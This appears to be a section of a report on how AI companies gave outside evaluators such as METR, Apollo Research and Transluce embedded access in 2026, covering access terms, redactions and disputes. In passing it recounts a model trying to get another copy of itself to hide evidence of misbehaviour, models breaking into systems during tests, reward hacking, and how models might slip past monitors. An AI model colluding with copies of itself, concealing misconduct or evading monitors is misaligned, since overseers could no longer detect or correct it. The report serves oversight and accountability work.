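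OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but warned that a future model with fewer recorded incidents might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose a company's monitors flag 50 bad actions by one model and 10 by the next. If the monitors catch half of the bad actions from each model, the true number has fallen from 100 to 20. If the second model hides better and the monitors catch only a tenth of its bad actions, the number is still 100. An evaluator would have to search the unflagged records to tell which is true. METR writes that conventional pre-release tests can't settle this question because answering it requires deep access to internal systems.

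METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's report for confidential information without altering its conclusions about risk, and METR says the review changed none of them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI had occasionally shown outsiders more of its own work. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing how OpenAI had tried to train dangerous abilities into the models. Their advice changed the final procedure. They reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own because few outsiders have the necessary computing infrastructure.

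### The pledges of September 2026

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. The argument for testing a whole product instead of its model therefore applies to a developer's internal systems too.

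In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12 by promising "employee-like access". Both companies also agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That commitment is easier to keep, since a company can work with an evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access.

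On September 22, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' pledges but warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

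### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but evaluators could examine that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

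The six members of the METR team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is there because Anthropic invited it, bank examiners have the legal powers of a government.

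METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

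METR published the first large results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms it describes are much less generous than those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The assessment may have started under an older agreement, but until METR publishes a report under the announced terms, readers can't assume they will see more of the evidence.

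METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Readers know roughly how much of the argument is missing, which they wouldn't if METR had also had to keep the redactions secret.

The access led to a public disagreement. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

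At Anthropic's request, METR is also investigating the break-ins that Claude carried out during security tests. This investigation is more directly relevant to scaffolding, because a faulty set-up had left the test machines online and nobody had read the transcripts closely enough to notice. Anthropic missed a whole set of transcripts in its first search, so an independent team that can choose what to search could be valuable.

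EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter in addition to access. Tests will be hard to repeat when the evidence can't leave the company, because another group would need similar access to check the result.

### OpenAI's four pilots

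OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a different task.

- *Apollo Research* is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- *METR* is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and has a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.
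- *Transluce* is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- *Goodfire* is analysing models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same comparison in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an independent check on the company.

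The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic and two of the agreements with OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way by mid-October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six | Subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Systems opened | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
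| Payment | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, as announced in October; any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | No veto for Anthropic | Two public reports | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
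| Right to disclose refusals | May say whether redactions are justified | May name questions it couldn't assess and statements OpenAI wouldn't confirm | Will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined |

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) states only that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI remove confidential information from the final report. Apollo's own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, adds that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may still remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable finding, so Apollo could publish a serious conclusion with little to support it. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

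Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule could keep rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, but it also means that Apollo can't publish an employee's warning without OpenAI's confirmation unless the records it can search support it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

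Transluce has an unusual option for resolving disputes about access or redactions. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce will publish the conditions it worked under, using the AEF-1 standard.

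The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger concession. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it finds that the model deceives people, the committee will learn of it but readers of the public report will not. The public may also know least about these models.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo is similarly cautious in titling its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

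In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, described limits on evaluators' access. Only two of the four organisations seemed to be able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has already approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, so the limits on talking to them are probably the most serious. People often learn that a document exists from a colleague's passing remark.

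Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the scope of Apollo's work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the "initial access" OpenAI intended to give, and he objected to Apollo trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes a memo in which Nightingale called the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

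The four claims are that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo planned one report on the training claim and a second on the other three. OpenAI may therefore have meant to open a small part of training first and more later, which would fit Chen's phrase. But unless the scope grows, Apollo can't do much to examine the last three claims.

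The third claim shows why. A single clear example would disprove it, but evaluators can support it only by searching a large share of the records. If *k* attempts are scattered at random and Apollo can search a fraction *f* of the records, the chance that its share includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the records contained three attempts, Apollo would have an 88% chance of finding at least one by searching half the records, but only a 14% chance by searching 5% of them. These figures assume that Apollo would recognise any attempt it saw. Finding no attempts in a small share of the records would therefore be very weak evidence that there were none in the rest.

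OpenAI has responded to the critics that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, that they can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

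Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners and useful questions. He also thinks people should say clearly that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a possible retreat. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

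Starting small is reasonable because both sides have to learn how to protect secrets, whom to talk to and which records are useful, and a six-week trial lets them do that with little effort. The terms are also better than the ones METR had in June, since the evaluators can now tell readers much more about what the company withheld. But a pilot can't support the claims that a full assessment would. Faisal writes that OpenAI has cited its outside evaluators in arguing against government-led oversight, and only a full assessment could support that argument.

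### What embedding could reveal about public products

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". That leaves out most of a public product's attack surface. Neither Apollo nor Transluce would have much reason to look for a flaw like EchoLeak. Apollo looks for models that turn against their developers, but a hijacked assistant is usually trying to follow instructions. The same is true of an assistant misled by a planted memory, and the published terms of the OpenAI pilots don't mention access to stored memories.

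Filters are a closer match to the monitors that Apollo will study. Those monitors are meant to detect sabotage by a model, while ChatGPT's filters are meant to detect dangerous requests and answers. Both may read a model's reasoning, so a way to evade one might suggest a way to evade the other. But a monitor that catches sabotage could still miss a disguised question about biology, so evaluators would have to test for that separately. UK AISI learned far more about public filters in 2025, when it could switch them off one at a time, than Apollo or Transluce is likely to learn from these pilots.

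The pilots could reveal most about internal logs. At OpenAI, METR can read records of the model's behaviour in the training run alongside the alerts from the company's monitors, and look for failures that the monitors missed. The pilots are less suited to examining customers' records. For example, nobody in them has the job of checking whether a business customer's audit log is complete. Korman found the gap in Copilot's audit log through that kind of check.

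METR's access at Anthropic is broader and might extend further into the products. An evaluator with the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors would have had a good chance of learning how Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked, and could have asked for the same tasks to be run with the safeguard on and off. It is less certain how much of what it learned METR could have published.

The narrow focus is easier to defend than the narrow access. Aim Labs, Varonis and Radware found serious flaws in public products without working inside Microsoft or OpenAI, but no outsider can inspect a training run without the developer's help. With only a few embedded evaluators, it makes sense to put them where nobody else can look. But outsiders also can't see stored memories or the exact text that a model receives. Apollo tests a developer's specific safety claims, so OpenAI could add a claim that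 ChatGPT doesn't save memories from a document without the user's knowledge, and let evaluators check it in test accounts.

### The dispute over British access

Government testers can also lose access that companies gave them voluntarily. UK AISI, for example, has no legal power to require it. Kelly reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were considering whether to withhold new models from UK AISI. The dispute over whether it could still examine American models before release continued into October.

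Without early access, UK AISI could still test released products as any customer can. But it could no longer see a classifier's response or remove a safeguard to find out what was behind it, unless the companies allowed this after release. Any flaw it found would already be in a product people were using, and attackers could look for the same flaw while the developer repaired it.

Embedded evaluators also depend on the company for access. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The right to report a refusal makes refusing more embarrassing for the company, and Apollo's complaint in December was an early test of how much that embarrassment influences the company. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks as of December 5.
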